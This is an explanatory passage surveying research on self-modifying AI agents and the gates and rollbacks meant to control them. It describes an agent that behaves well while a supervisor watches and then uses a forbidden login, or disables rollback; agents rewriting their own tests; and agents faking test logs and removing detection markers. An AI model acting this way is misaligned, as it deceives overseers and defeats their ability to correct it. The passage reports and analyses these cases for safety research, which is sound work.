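As an example, let the assistant's utility be 1 for each completed task and 0 otherwise. It completes 60% of its tasks, and each task counts 1% less than the one before. Its expected total is then $0.6/0.01 = 60$, and the highest possible total is 100. It discovers that it can replace its utility function with one that always gives 1. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three types of agent, which would respond differently:

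| Type of agent | How it evaluates the future | Value of replacing the utility function | Value of leaving it alone | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever utility function it will have then | 100 | 60 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, assuming that its behaviour won't change | 60 | 60 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, allowing for changes in its behaviour | 10 | 60 | Leaves it alone |

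The figure of 10 assumes that an assistant with nothing left to gain would complete only 10% of its tasks.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. Self-modification is harmless in this sense, so the agent needs no special penalty for it. The proof assumes that the agent knows how each modification will affect it. It also covers only changes to the agent itself, so it does not rule out that a chess-playing agent might keep its utility function but tamper with the program that reports who won.

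"Harmless" here means harmless by the agent's own standard. If the utility function counts completed tasks and ignores whose login the assistant used, a realistic assistant may adopt the rule about searching the mailbox. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, it would also resist attempts to correct the utility function, since a corrected version of itself would complete fewer tasks.

### An agent that expects to be reverted

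Everitt and colleagues don't consider the case where someone else changes the agent back, but their reasoning extends to it. Suppose the mailbox rule raises the assistant's completion rate from 60% to 80%, and the supervisor watches for 100 tasks. If it sees a forbidden login, it permanently reverts the rule. Otherwise it stops watching. With the same discounting, everything after the first 100 tasks has weight $w = 0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$.

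The assistant could use the rule openly and lose it after 100 tasks, for an expected total of $80 - 20w \approx 72.7$. Or it could behave as before while the supervisor is watching and use the rule afterwards, for a lower expected total of $60 + 20w \approx 67.3$. But if each task counts only 0.1% less than the one before, $w$ is about 0.90, and waiting becomes the better choice, with a total of about 781 compared with 619 for open use. In general, waiting is better when $w$ is more than one half. A patient agent that understands the supervisor therefore has a reason to behave well until the probation ends, and this reason comes entirely from the goal of completing tasks.

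The patient assistant would do better still by disabling the rollback. It would then expect a total of 800, because the rule would be in force from the start with no risk of being lost. Adding a large enough penalty for forbidden logins to the utility function would remove all these incentives, but the supervisor would then have much less to revert.

These calculations assume that the assistant plans ahead with an accurate picture of the supervisor. An agent that learns by trial and error might instead discover which situations lead to interference. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong asked when a learner that people sometimes interrupt will still learn to behave as if it would never be interrupted.

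The answer depends on details of the learning rule. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the learner's estimate of the total reward it will get from action $a$ in situation $s$. After receiving reward $r$ and reaching situation $s'$, two standard methods move the estimate towards different targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}}).$$

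Here $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available in $s'$, whereas Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, even if a supervisor forced it.

Suppose the assistant can file a report through the browser, which is worth 10, or through its own script, which is worth 8. The supervisor watches only the browser and stops half the attempts there, which makes them worth 0. Ignoring discounting, Sarsa learns that the browser is worth about 5 and switches to the script. Q-learning still values the browser at 10, because the best action there is still to file the report. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning is safely interruptible in their sense, and that a small modification makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

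A rollback, unlike an interruption, changes the learner itself. If the supervisor restores everything, including the learned estimates, the assistant forgets both the rule and the rollback, so it can't learn to avoid rollbacks. If the supervisor restores only the rule file, the assistant's memory may still hold a note that the rule disappeared after a login as Tom. Restoring the memory as well would remove the note, but not a copy the assistant had already sent to the bookkeeping agent. An agent built on a language model might not need to experience a rollback at all, because it could read about the supervisor in the company's documentation.

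## Experiments on gates that decide which changes persist

Most published experiments on self-modification involve agents much simpler than one that plans around its supervisor. A language model proposes changes to itself that might help with its tasks, a gate accepts some of them, and researchers measure the result. The gate still accepts harmful changes, often without any sign of deception by the model.

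### Selection by benchmark score

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but it tests whether a change helps instead of requiring a proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that nobody can prove in practice whether a change such as an extra tool will help a coding agent, because that depends on the model's training and the task.

The machine starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, it picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark tests, proposes an improvement and writes it into its code to create a new agent. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and stronger agents then attempt more. A new agent enters the archive if its code compiles and it can still edit software, even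 if it scores lower than its parent.

The gate is therefore very loose, and the score mainly affects how often an agent becomes a parent. The parent always stays in the archive, so the archive also serves as a set of restore points. Keeping weaker agents proved useful, since some ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents. The best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in software projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On a second benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The machine did worse when it always built on the latest agent or when the original agent wrote all the changes.

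These scores measure only programming ability, so an agent that used other people's passwords could enter the archive as long as it could still write code. For safety, Zhang and colleagues relied on closed test environments and human oversight.

### Fixes that break something else

A gate can also check whether a change damages something that already works. The Self-Healing Harness of Tayebati and colleagues does this in the last of four stages:

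1. **Detect.** An evaluator scores the agent's work from 0 to 1 after each turn. The harness reacts if a progress score goes ten turns without rising by at least 0.02 while its best value is below 0.5, or if it falls more than 0.15 below its best value.
2. **Notice.** The harness describes the problem in a workspace that the agent can read.
3. **Heal.** The agent inspects the record of the failure and writes a rule to prevent it.
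4. **Validate.** The gate decides whether the rule persists.

In the last stage, the gate replays up to three sessions with the same kind of failure and up to two protected cases, which are recorded sessions in which some scores were good. The gate accepts the rule only if the score the rule is meant to improve rises by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions and no score falls by 0.05 or more in any replayed session. For example, the gate rejects a rule that raises the task completion score by 0.30 but lowers the tool use score by 0.06 in another session.

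Tayebati and colleagues ran four models on four sets of tasks, with and without the harness, which gave 16 matched pairs. The agents proposed 2,306 rules and the gate accepted 1,244 of them. It accepted 420 rules and rejected 383 based on replay. Of those rejected, 211 had improved the original failure but damaged something that previously worked, and the other 172 had not improved it. A gate that looked only at the original failure would also have accepted the 211, which would have made up a third of the rules it accepted on replay.

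Some of the 211 rules may have been harmless. Language models' results vary from one run to the next, and the harness selects failed sessions for their low scores and protected cases for their high ones. On a second attempt, low scores tend to rise and high scores to fall even if nothing has changed. Because the gate compares each replay with the original recording, these shifts could look like a fix with a side effect. A fresh run under the old rules would have been a better comparison. Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that differences near the margin may be due to chance, and they did not measure how often a repeated replay gives the same verdict. However, some of the damage was large, including a fall of 0.60 in task completion. The gate must also have missed some damage, since it replayed at most two protected cases per round and did not select them for their relevance to the new rule.

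The other 679 rejections are harder to interpret because Tayebati and colleagues attribute them to trials in new sessions but list only 439 such trial events for the benchmarks on which the gate rejected anything.

On one benchmark of command-line tasks, replay was impossible because it would have meant rebuilding the whole environment for each rule. The gate instead tested each rule in three new sessions. If there was no earlier record, the gate treated the failure as having happened every time before, so a rule could pass unless the failure returned in all three sessions. All 70 rules that the agents proposed on this benchmark passed. These trials include no protected cases, so they cannot detect side effects.

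Average task scores were higher with the harness in all 16 pairs, but only two of the differences were statistically clear. In one, a comparison on 166 tasks, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. The harness increased the cost of the runs by 72%, and they took about 1.7 to 7 times as long. Tayebati and colleagues did not test a version that accepted every rule immediately, so the gain might come from writing rules at all rather than from the gate.

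### Rules that pass one at a time

In one configuration, the benefit disappeared as rules accumulated, even though every rule had passed the gate. An agent built on the model GPT-5.6 Luna used simulated apps for everyday tasks such as email and shopping. During the first quarter of the tasks, it had an average of 13 active rules and scored 0.017 higher than the same agent without the harness. By the last quarter, it had 70 rules and scored 0.016 lower.

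Tayebati and colleagues suggest that the rules conflicted, or that the number of rules distracted the model. By the last quarter, the agent was processing about 2.5 times as much text per turn as it did without the harness. But the decline was the only significant one among the five configurations they tracked over time. If the rules had no effect, a result this strong would still appear in at least one of five configurations about 10% of the time.

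The harness also checks the whole set of rules, but this check did not detect the decline. It replays recorded failures and tests for a drop of at least 0.05 in a single session. The decline averaged less than that and was spread over many tasks that the harness had never recorded.

### Safeguards that overlap

Some harmful changes don't lower any score. Suppose Maria's rule file tells the assistant to use only logins from her password store, and to stop if the account name shown after a login isn't hers. Either rule alone might keep the assistant from working in Tom's account. If the assistant deletes one, tests will still pass, but Maria will have only the other rule to protect her.

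So, Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, studied this with an agent whose notes contained saved logins. In the tasks designed to reveal harm, one of these logins belonged to another user and worked, although the task never required it. A program recorded any misuse, so the measurement did not depend on an AI judge. The instructions contained four safeguards:

- An owner label put the owner's name on every saved login.
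- A matching rule allowed a saved login only if it matched the user's own.
- An account check made the agent confirm, after logging in, that the account was the user's.
- A general rule forbade the use of anyone else's credentials.

Using the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, So and colleagues measured misuse for all 16 subsets of these safeguards. They counted a set of instructions as protected if the agent misused credentials in at most 5% of the harm tasks. Without safeguards, the agent misused credentials in 69% of these tasks. On its own, the owner label reduced this to zero, the matching rule to 0.8%, the general rule to 17%, and the account check to 42%.

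A deletion is *masked* if the instructions are protected both before and after it. The *margin* is the smallest number of deletions that would leave them unprotected. For a set of safeguards $T$ with misuse rate $h(T)$,

$$m(T)=\min\{|T\setminus T'| : T'\subseteq T,\ h(T')>0.05\}.$$

The full set of safeguards had a margin of 2. Deleting any one was harmless, but deleting both the owner label and the matching rule raised misuse to 5.8%.

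Then So and colleagues ran 411 loops under ten gate rules, some with this agent and some with one that cleared out old data on a simulated server. In 393 loops, a script proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard each round. The gate normally compared the old and new instructions on 40 tasks, about four of which could reveal harm. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the instructions freely.

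One gate accepted a deletion if the agent solved more tasks and no new misuse appeared on any harm task in the batch. In one loop, it accepted the deletion of the account check, then the owner label and then the general rule, leaving only the matching rule. The margin had fallen from 2 to 1. With the remaining instructions, DeepSeek misused credentials in only 2.5% of runs on new tasks. But when So and colleagues gave the same instructions to a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, it misused credentials in 57.5% of runs, compared with none with all four safeguards and 60% with no safeguards.

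This gate audited every harm task in its batch, but there were only four. If the true misuse rate were 5%, an audit of four tasks would find any misuse only about 19% of the time.

A bigger audit solves only part of the problem. With 120 audit runs for each version, none of six loops ended unprotected, but five ended with a margin of 1. The audit correctly showed that each new version was safe with DeepSeek, but it did not test what would happen if another safeguard failed or the model changed.

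The 57.5% figure depends heavily on the model. Two stronger models misused credentials in at most 5% of runs with the same instructions. Qwen3-30B solved only about 5% of the ordinary tasks, which means few companies would switch to it for this work. The experiment shows that safeguards can be interchangeable for one model and not for another, but not how often a realistic change of model would cause such harm.

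### Why a larger test deleted more safeguards

A gate may accept a deletion by chance. The simplest gate in the study accepted any version that solved more tasks in the batch. It accepted 63% of masked deletions, but it would also have accepted an estimated 36% of edits that changed nothing. Five of its six loops with DeepSeek ended unprotected.

A significance test prevents most of these accidents. The one used by So and colleagues counts only the tasks on which exactly one of the two versions succeeds. If the versions are equally good, each of these tasks is equally likely to favour either, so the chance that five such tasks all favour the new version is 1 in 32, or about 3%. This is below the usual limit of 5%, so the gate accepts the change. With four such tasks the chance is about 6%, and the gate rejects the change. This gate accepted two of 42 masked deletions, and none of its six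 loops ended unprotected.

But some safeguards do make an agent less successful. On the simulated server, one safeguard required the agent to ask an entry's owner before deleting it, and the agent could fail the task if the owner didn't answer. Removing the safeguard therefore improved task success, the only thing the gate measured. Like the changes in the series Moser and colleagues constructed, the removal raised the score while making the system worse in a way the score didn't cover.

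A larger batch makes smaller improvements detectable. If a deletion raises the success rate by $g$, the strength of the evidence over $n$ tasks is roughly

$$z=\frac{g\sqrt{n}}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much the difference between the versions varies from task to task. The minimum of five tasks makes this effect stronger in small batches. Five tasks are 25% of a batch of 20, 12.5% of a batch of 40 and about 4% of a batch of 120.

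So and colleagues varied how much the safeguard reduced the success rate by changing how often the owner stayed silent. When the reduction was 15 percentage points, all six loops with 20-task batches stayed protected, and all six with 40-task batches lost protection. When it was only about three points, none of the 40-task loops lost protection, but five of the six 120-task loops did. The 120-task result is less reliable because those batches repeated tasks from a pool of 60. Counting each task only once would have reversed four of the ten acceptances in the 120-task loops. The comparison between 20 and 40 tasks doesn't have this problem.

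More testing usually improves a gate's decisions, and here it did by the gate's own standard. The gate more reliably detected that the agent solved more tasks without the safeguard, but its standard still gave no weight to the safeguard itself.

### Gates that kept the redundancy

The results for DeepSeek and the saved logins show how much the choice of gate mattered. Each row covers six loops in which a script proposed the deletions.

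| The gate accepts a deletion if | Loops that lost protection | Average final margin | Misuse with Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent solves more tasks | 5 | 0.33 | 48% |
| It solves more tasks, with no new misuse in the batch | 1 | 0.83 | 40% |
| It solves more tasks and passes an audit of 120 runs | 0 | 1.17 | 21% |
| It solves more tasks and would stay protected if any one remaining safeguard failed | 0 | 1.33 | 4% |
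| The improvement is statistically significant | 0 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

The gate in the fourth row tests for redundancy directly by removing each remaining safeguard in turn and requiring misuse to stay at or below 5% in 30 test runs. Four of its six loops still ended with a margin of 1, because 30 runs can't reliably distinguish a rate just below 5% from one just above it.

The significance test did best in this setting, where the safeguards had little measurable effect on success, but much of its protection came from rejecting almost everything. It accepted a real improvement of 7.5 percentage points only 8% of the time, compared with 96% for the simplest gate. Its small errors also add up over many rounds. In a simulation, the probability that a loop had lost protection rose from 0.3% after eight rounds to 19% after 64 and 77% after 200.

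When the safeguards on the simulated server greatly hindered the agents' work, the significance test often let the agents delete them. The gate that tested for redundancy kept all six loops protected, but its final agents solved 35 percentage points fewer tasks than those from the simplest gate. Making just the rule about asking the owner read-only also protected all six loops and reduced the share of tasks solved by only about five points, but it requires the designer to know in advance which safeguard matters most.

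Read-only rules also leave other text open to change. In four loops in which a language model rewrote the instructions freely, So and colleagues restored the original safety rules after every edit. The final agents caused no harm with DeepSeek and caused harm in about 2% of runs with Qwen3-30B. But one of them had gained a new tip, outside those rules, that discouraged extra account checks. The gate that tested for redundancy had a similar weakness. It checked whether each safeguard was present, and in all three loops with free rewriting it let the matching rule weaken.

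So and colleagues also ran GEPA, an existing program that uses a language model to improve prompts, three times. All three final versions kept the credential rules word for word, but in two of them GEPA had turned the template for saved logins into an instruction to log in with those credentials. DeepSeek still followed the safety rules, but Qwen3-30B misused credentials in two of 40 runs with one version and five of 40 with the other. It had misused none in 80 runs with the original instructions. Three runs of GEPA are too few to estimate how often such changes happen.

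Before the relevant tests, So and colleagues registered 177 predictions, of which 113 held, 49 failed, nine held in part and six could not be scored. In the 14 tests behind the main claims, seven predictions held. They report that none of the failures reverses a claim, and some effects were stronger than predicted. But they developed their account of chance deletions only after an earlier prediction had failed to replicate, so it needs a new test.

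### Tests that the agent can change

In all these loops, the agent could change its instructions but not the test. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite both. Seven language models each wrote programs to play five Atari video games. In each of ten rounds, a model edited its program and the tests it used to judge the program. The researchers then measured the program's performance in games the model couldn't see, under altered conditions such as actions that sometimes repeated.

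All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the models' own tests, but 15 of them played worse than random. For example, GPT-5.5's program for the game Seaquest got a perfect score on the model's own tests but earned no points in the hidden games, while random play averaged 68.

Some models never found a good strategy, while others found one and then overwrote it. In one series of edits for the game Breakout, the hidden score rose to 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2. The program passed nearly all of the model's own tests throughout. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because one misunderstanding can affect both the program and its tests, as in a recovery block whose routines and test come from the same model.

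Guo and colleagues tried two restrictions on the tests. One allowed only edits that made the tests stricter, though a strict test is of little use if it examines the wrong situations. The other required the program to beat a trivial baseline. In Breakout, each restriction lowered the average scores of four of the six models compared with no protection.

They also derive a limit for any gate that relies only on evidence visible to the agent. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of rejecting a harmless change and $\beta$ the probability of accepting a harmful one. Then

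$$\alpha+\beta \ge 1-\mathrm{TV}(P_+,P_-),$$

where $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the distributions of the evidence for harmless and harmful changes. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. Suppose that the only evidence is whether the agent's tests pass, and that they pass for 95% of harmless changes and 90% of harmful ones. TV is then 0.05, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.95. An outside test helps only if it separates good changes from bad ones better than this.

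The paper's own design, SEAL, adds a fixed test that the agent can neither see nor edit. SEAL compares the new program with the current one and reports to the agent only whether it has accepted the change. If the new program does clearly worse, SEAL keeps the old program and its tests. In Breakout, SEAL raised the average final score for all six models, in one case from 7.9 to 30.0. In 12 further comparisons on three other games, it did better than no protection in nine, equally well in two and worse in one.

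Much of the benefit may come from keeping the old version when a change is rejected, whichever test the gate uses. In a smaller comparison that gave each method the same number of proposals, the average final score was 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with SEAL. A gate that used the agent's own tests but kept the old version after a rejection scored 13.9, which is about 80% of SEAL's gain. In the main experiment, which did not equalise the number of proposals, SEAL had a larger advantage over that gate for most models. The averages come from only three runs per model and often vary widely, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

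SEAL's hidden test is also only a sample. SEAL accepted one change that raised the score on that test from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the score in the separate evaluation from 17.6 to 13.8.

An agent that cannot edit a test may still be able to edit the evidence the test relies on. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, describes agents that falsely claimed to have run software tests. They faked logs of successful tests and later treated those logs as proof that their code worked. The developers added markers to identify real tool use and asked the system to make fewer false claims. In several cases it did, but in others the agent removed the markers despite an instruction not to, and the detector reported success, in one case with a perfect score.

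The developers discovered the removal because the archive recorded every code change. A supervisor for Maria's assistant could reduce this risk by checking logins in the expenses site's own records instead of in a log the assistant writes.

### Combining the gates, and changing the weights

These failures need different remedies. A sealed test like SEAL's would still accept most masked deletions, because the agent passes it before and after the deletion. Testing what happens when another safeguard fails would reveal the lost redundancy, but only if the agent can't rewrite that test or mislabel its safeguards. Tayebati and colleagues' gate is outside the agent's control and checks for side effects, but it would probably accept a masked deletion that improved the target score.

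None of the four studies tested an agent that deliberately tried to get past a gate over many rounds, though the removal of the markers comes close. Three judged changes mainly by task performance. Only So and colleagues measured violations of a specific prohibition such as the credential requirement, and in most of their loops a script chose the deletions. Their acceptance rates therefore show how gates respond to proposed deletions of safeguards, but don't measure how often agents would propose them.

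All four studies also left the models' weights fixed. The agents edited written instructions or program code, so the researchers could read each change, remove one safeguard and run the agent again. Weights have no separate lines to remove, so these methods don't apply to them directly. Zhang and colleagues imagined agents that also rewrite their own training programs, but left that experiment for later work.

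## Experiments on whether a change can be undone

Gates let some harmful changes through, so a supervisor must also be able to remove a change that is already in use. Researchers have tested removal much less than gates. Chen and colleagues found plenty of work on screening and blocking, but little on repairing what a bad change leaves behind.

### Information that a change destroys

Suppose Maria's assistant waits 30 seconds for the expenses site to reply before it gives up, and then changes this setting to 60. Its settings file now contains only the number 60, with nothing to show that the old value was 30 or that there was an old value at all. To undo the change, the supervisor needs a record from before it. If the record shows 30, the supervisor writes 30 back, and if it shows that the setting didn't exist, the supervisor deletes the setting.

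Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) use a timeout like this one to introduce *EvoUndo*, a system that tests whether an agent's changes to its own harness can be reversed. The recovery procedure has to read the record, because a fixed instruction to set the timeout to 30 would be wrong for an assistant that had started at 45.

Undoing other changes takes more than restoring an old value. Suppose every outgoing message passes through a spelling check and then a confidentiality filter, and the assistant inserts a new step ahead of both. To undo this, the supervisor must remove the new step and keep the others in order. If a change opens a network connection, the connection's identifier doesn't exist until the change runs, so no earlier record can contain it. EvoUndo therefore also keeps a list of what each change creates.

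### Testing the recovery program

In EvoUndo, a language model writes the change, a program that records information beforehand, a recovery program, and a list of the parts of the harness that the change affects. Let $s$ be the state before the change, $m(s)$ the state after it, $w(s)$ the record, and $r$ the list of things the change created. The recovery program $u$ must produce a state equivalent to the original:

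$$u\big(m(s),\,w(s),\,r\big) \simeq s.$$

Equivalent states can differ in details such as file timestamps, but the contents of files and the order of processing steps must match. Everything outside the declared list must be exactly as it was. EvoUndo also measures a change's effects itself and rejects any change whose list omits an effect, so the model can't make the test easier by declaring less. In a separate check, EvoUndo caught all 300 lists that the researchers deliberately left incomplete.

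The recovery program must work from altered starting states, for instance when a setting is missing or a tool with the same name already exists. It must succeed in all ten development states and in at least 19 of 20 states in each of two hidden sets, one of which contains unfamiliar structures. A program that failed in a tenth of starting states would pass the whole test only about 5% of the time.

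Sah and colleagues had the model gpt-oss-120b propose one change for each of 600 tasks. Of these, 478 were useful, but 197 of the useful changes (41%) failed the recovery test. A gate that measured only usefulness would have accepted all 478. Tasks about chains of processing steps accounted for 75 of the failures, and tasks about simple settings like the timeout had none.

The researchers then asked the model to repair the 197 failures. They kept each change fixed, so that the model couldn't pass by making the change do nothing. The model repaired none of the failures when given any of four kinds of feedback and up to four attempts per failure. It repaired six when it started again without feedback. With the same four kinds of feedback, it had repaired between 101 and 117 of 120 recovery programs that the researchers had damaged on purpose, so its success on artificial faults was a poor guide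 to whether it could repair its own.

### Missing details and missing operations

Sah and colleagues wrote a reference solver, an ordinary program with full access to the state, to find out how many of the 197 failures were repairable. The model had been writing its recovery programs in a basic language that can restore settings, prompts, tools and routing rules. The solver recovered 48 of the failures using that language. It recovered 191 using a richer language that can also restore files, network connections, event handlers and the order of processing steps, and can combine several recoveries in sequence. The researchers attribute the other six to shortcomings of the solver and don't claim that recovery is impossible.

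The model then received each combination of two kinds of feedback and the two languages. General feedback named the affected part of the harness. Detailed feedback added exact locations, the order of the effects, and the differences that remained after the attempted recovery.

| Feedback | Recovery language | Repaired, of 48 that the solver recovered in the basic language | Repaired, of 143 that it recovered only in the richer one |
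|---|---|---|---|
| General | Basic | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed | Basic | 38 | 0 |
| General | Richer | 38 | 142 |
| Detailed | Richer | 34 | 133 |

The model could write a working recovery program in the 48 cases once it had an exact description of what remained wrong. No amount of detail helped in the 143 cases until the language had the necessary operations.

The two causes are less separate than this suggests, because even without detailed feedback, the richer language also rescued 38 of the 48. This is possibly because EvoUndo rejects any attempt that uses an operation outside the permitted language, so a model limited to the basic language can waste attempts. The figure of 142 also overstates the richer language's benefit, since the researchers chose its additional operations after examining these same failures.

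The model wrote a recovery program that passed for 126 of 300 new tasks (42%), compared with 461 of 600 (77%) after repair in the main experiment. The new test was stricter, as it used 100 hidden states and gave the model no feedback from them. In the main experiment, the model had received summary scores from the hidden sets.

Detailed feedback seemed to do harm when the model had the richer language, lowering the number of repairs from 142 to 133. This didn't replicate with another model, Qwen3.8-27B, which repaired 18 of 48 failures with general feedback and 21 with detailed feedback, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The benefits of detailed feedback and of the richer language did reappear, but the richer language helped Qwen much less. With general feedback, gpt-oss-120b had repaired 47 of the same 48 failures.

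On the new tasks, a stricter test also rejected good recovery programs. With two development states, 179 programs passed, and 30 of those failed the hidden test. With 20 development states, every program that passed also passed the hidden test, but the number of successful recoveries fell from 149 to 105. A program that works from 96% of starting states has only a 44% chance of passing all 20.

### Saving the old values

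A supervisor could instead save the old values and restore them, without using a model to write anything. Restoring a complete earlier copy would discard every later improvement, so the supervisor would restore only the values that the unwanted change overwrote.

Sah and colleagues tested this on the 300 new tasks by making a second, legitimate change before undoing the first. An attempt succeeded only if it undid the first change and kept the second:

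| Method | Successes when the later change affected another part of the harness | Successes when it affected the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a complete copy | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore only the values the change overwrote | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Run EvoUndo's recovery program | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

EvoUndo never succeeded where saving and restoring the overwritten values failed, and recovery caches already used that simpler method in the 1970s. Sah and colleagues intend EvoUndo for cases where a supervisor can't restore the old values directly, but they haven't shown that it does better there. Both methods struggled when two changes affected the same part. For example, if both changes add a step to the same chain, undoing the first by restoring the old chain also removes the second.

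All these results come from a simulated harness whose state the researchers could inspect completely. They left out outside services and programs beyond the harness's control, and they note that irreversible effects need compensation instead. Similarly, in the runtime for self-extending agents in *L3M* (2026), rewinding an agent restores the files listed in an undo journal but can't take back a web request that has already been sent.

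EvoUndo's test also checks only that the earlier state has returned, not that this state met a requirement such as the one about credentials.

### Notes, skills and copies

A note that Tom's password works can remain after the rule about searching the mailbox is gone, and so can anything the assistant has made from that note. For example, the assistant may have turned the note into a skill, a saved procedure for filing reports. Deleting the note does not remove the skill, which now works without it.

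Chen and colleagues call such derived items descendants. They cite SkillJack, an attack study whose abstract reports that 80% of attacks carried out through skills still worked after the original poisoned records were gone. Those attacks were deliberate, so the figure doesn't show how often a careless note would survive this way.

A period without harm after a rollback isn't good evidence that the change's descendants are gone, because an unsafe skill does nothing until an agent uses it for a task. In SkillMisevo-Bench, another benchmark that Chen and colleagues describe, all 21 configurations of self-evolving agents wrote unsafe skills, but only 15 still caused harm in a fresh session.

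To trace descendants, the supervisor needs a lineage record, which lists the sources of every note, skill and summary. It can then start from the bad rule and follow the links forward, into other agents if necessary, as in the domino effect. But the links can break. For example, if the assistant condenses 40 notes into one page of advice on the expenses site, it may be impossible to tell which sentences depend on the note about Tom.

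Chen and colleagues recommend isolating suspect items before deleting them, because deletion can destroy the evidence of what came from them. The supervisor should then list the descendants it has found, repair them, test whether the old behaviour returns, and state which places it couldn't inspect. A supervisor that repairs all nine descendants it found has a perfect score on its own list, even if it missed a tenth. Their survey reports no test of the whole procedure. The closest result it describes is for SafeEvolve, a method that retires risky skills. In two sets of runs, the agents never retrieved a retired skill again, but the tests didn't cover everything derived from those skills.

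For a stolen password there is a simpler remedy. If Tom changes it, every copy stops working, including those that nobody has found.

### Permissions that a restored version could claim twice

Some data should keep its current value when the supervisor restores an earlier version. Suppose Maria's company lets the assistant spend 100 euros on booking fees. Version A spends 30, and the supervisor saves a restore point that includes the remaining allowance of 70. Version B replaces A and spends another 60. If the supervisor then restores everything, version A can spend another 70, bringing the total to 160 euros.

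Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, propose keeping the allowance in a ledger outside the agent, which a rollback never rewinds. If $B$ is the original grant, $c$ the total that all versions have spent, and $b_g$ the amount that active version $g$ may still spend, the ledger enforces

$$c+\sum_g b_g \le B.$$

Here $B=100$ and $c=90$, so the restored version may use only 10. If the supervisor runs two copies of it side by side, they have to share that 10. Copying the old allowance to both would let them use 140.

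In this design, a rollback creates a new version even if it matches an old version byte for byte. The restored version gets a new serial number and needs fresh approval. Zhu and Wang prove that it can't reuse the old version's approvals or spent allowance, essentially because those records refer to an identifier that includes the old serial number.

The design also affects the order in which a supervisor should act. The restored version A receives its authority from version B, which it replaces. If the supervisor has revoked B's authority because B misbehaved, everything that derives its authority from B loses it too, including the restored A. Someone independent of the agent must then issue a new grant.

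The proof depends on several conditions. Every action that needs permission must pass through a checkpoint that consults the ledger, and each action's description must include everything relevant to the permission. Nobody may forge or rewrite records, and the ledger must record every version's parent. One version must replace another in a single step, so that the two are never active together. The people or systems that approve a version must be independent of whoever proposed it.

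Zhu and Wang also built a prototype, which correctly decided all 32 test cases, 14 to allow and 18 to refuse, with verdicts fixed in advance. A simplified control that compared each new version separately with its parent's limits got 29 right, and one of its errors was to let two copies each claim the full allowance. In another test, earlier versions had spent 90 of 100 units, and the prototype let the successor spend the last 10 and refused any more. Zhu and Wang also interrupted a replacement at 16 points, and each time the prototype recovered with exactly one version active.

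These tests show that the prototype follows its rules in cases its designers chose, but not that a company could route every action through the checkpoint. A real deployment would also need to verify who is sending each command, which the prototype doesn't do. Without that check, an assistant that could pose as an independent approver might approve its own restored version.

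## Rollbacks in deployed software and AI models

Companies have changed and restored live systems for decades, and some have published detailed accounts of what went wrong. In these accounts, employees made each change and decided whether to reverse it; no system modified itself. But a supervisor of a self-modifying system faces the same sequence of events. A change passes some test, goes into use and does harm, and then somebody tries to undo it.

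### Knight Capital, 2012

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a software update. The update changed a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

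The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 it moved the code that counted completed trades and signaled Power Peg when to stop, and never retested the function.

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no one else checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to four million trades.

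Starting at 8:01 a.m., before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but staff didn't generally read such messages. Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. These grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the limit would have acted almost at once.

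While looking for the fault, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made the problem worse. Orders with the flag kept arriving, and the flag now triggered Power Peg in the old software on all eight servers. The old software had been harmless before only because no order carried the flag.

Before restoring an earlier version, a supervisor has to check that it is safe with the inputs the system receives now. Suppose an old rule let Maria's assistant use any login in a folder, at a time when the folder held only hers. If the IT department has since added Tom's login, restoring the rule would let the assistant use his too.

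Stopping Knight's program didn't cancel the trades or help other investors who had bought or sold at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

### CrowdStrike, 2024

CrowdStrike's security software runs on customers' computers and regularly receives files describing suspicious behaviour to look for. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company released a file that crashed Windows machines. It withdrew the file at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the file affected 8.5 million devices.

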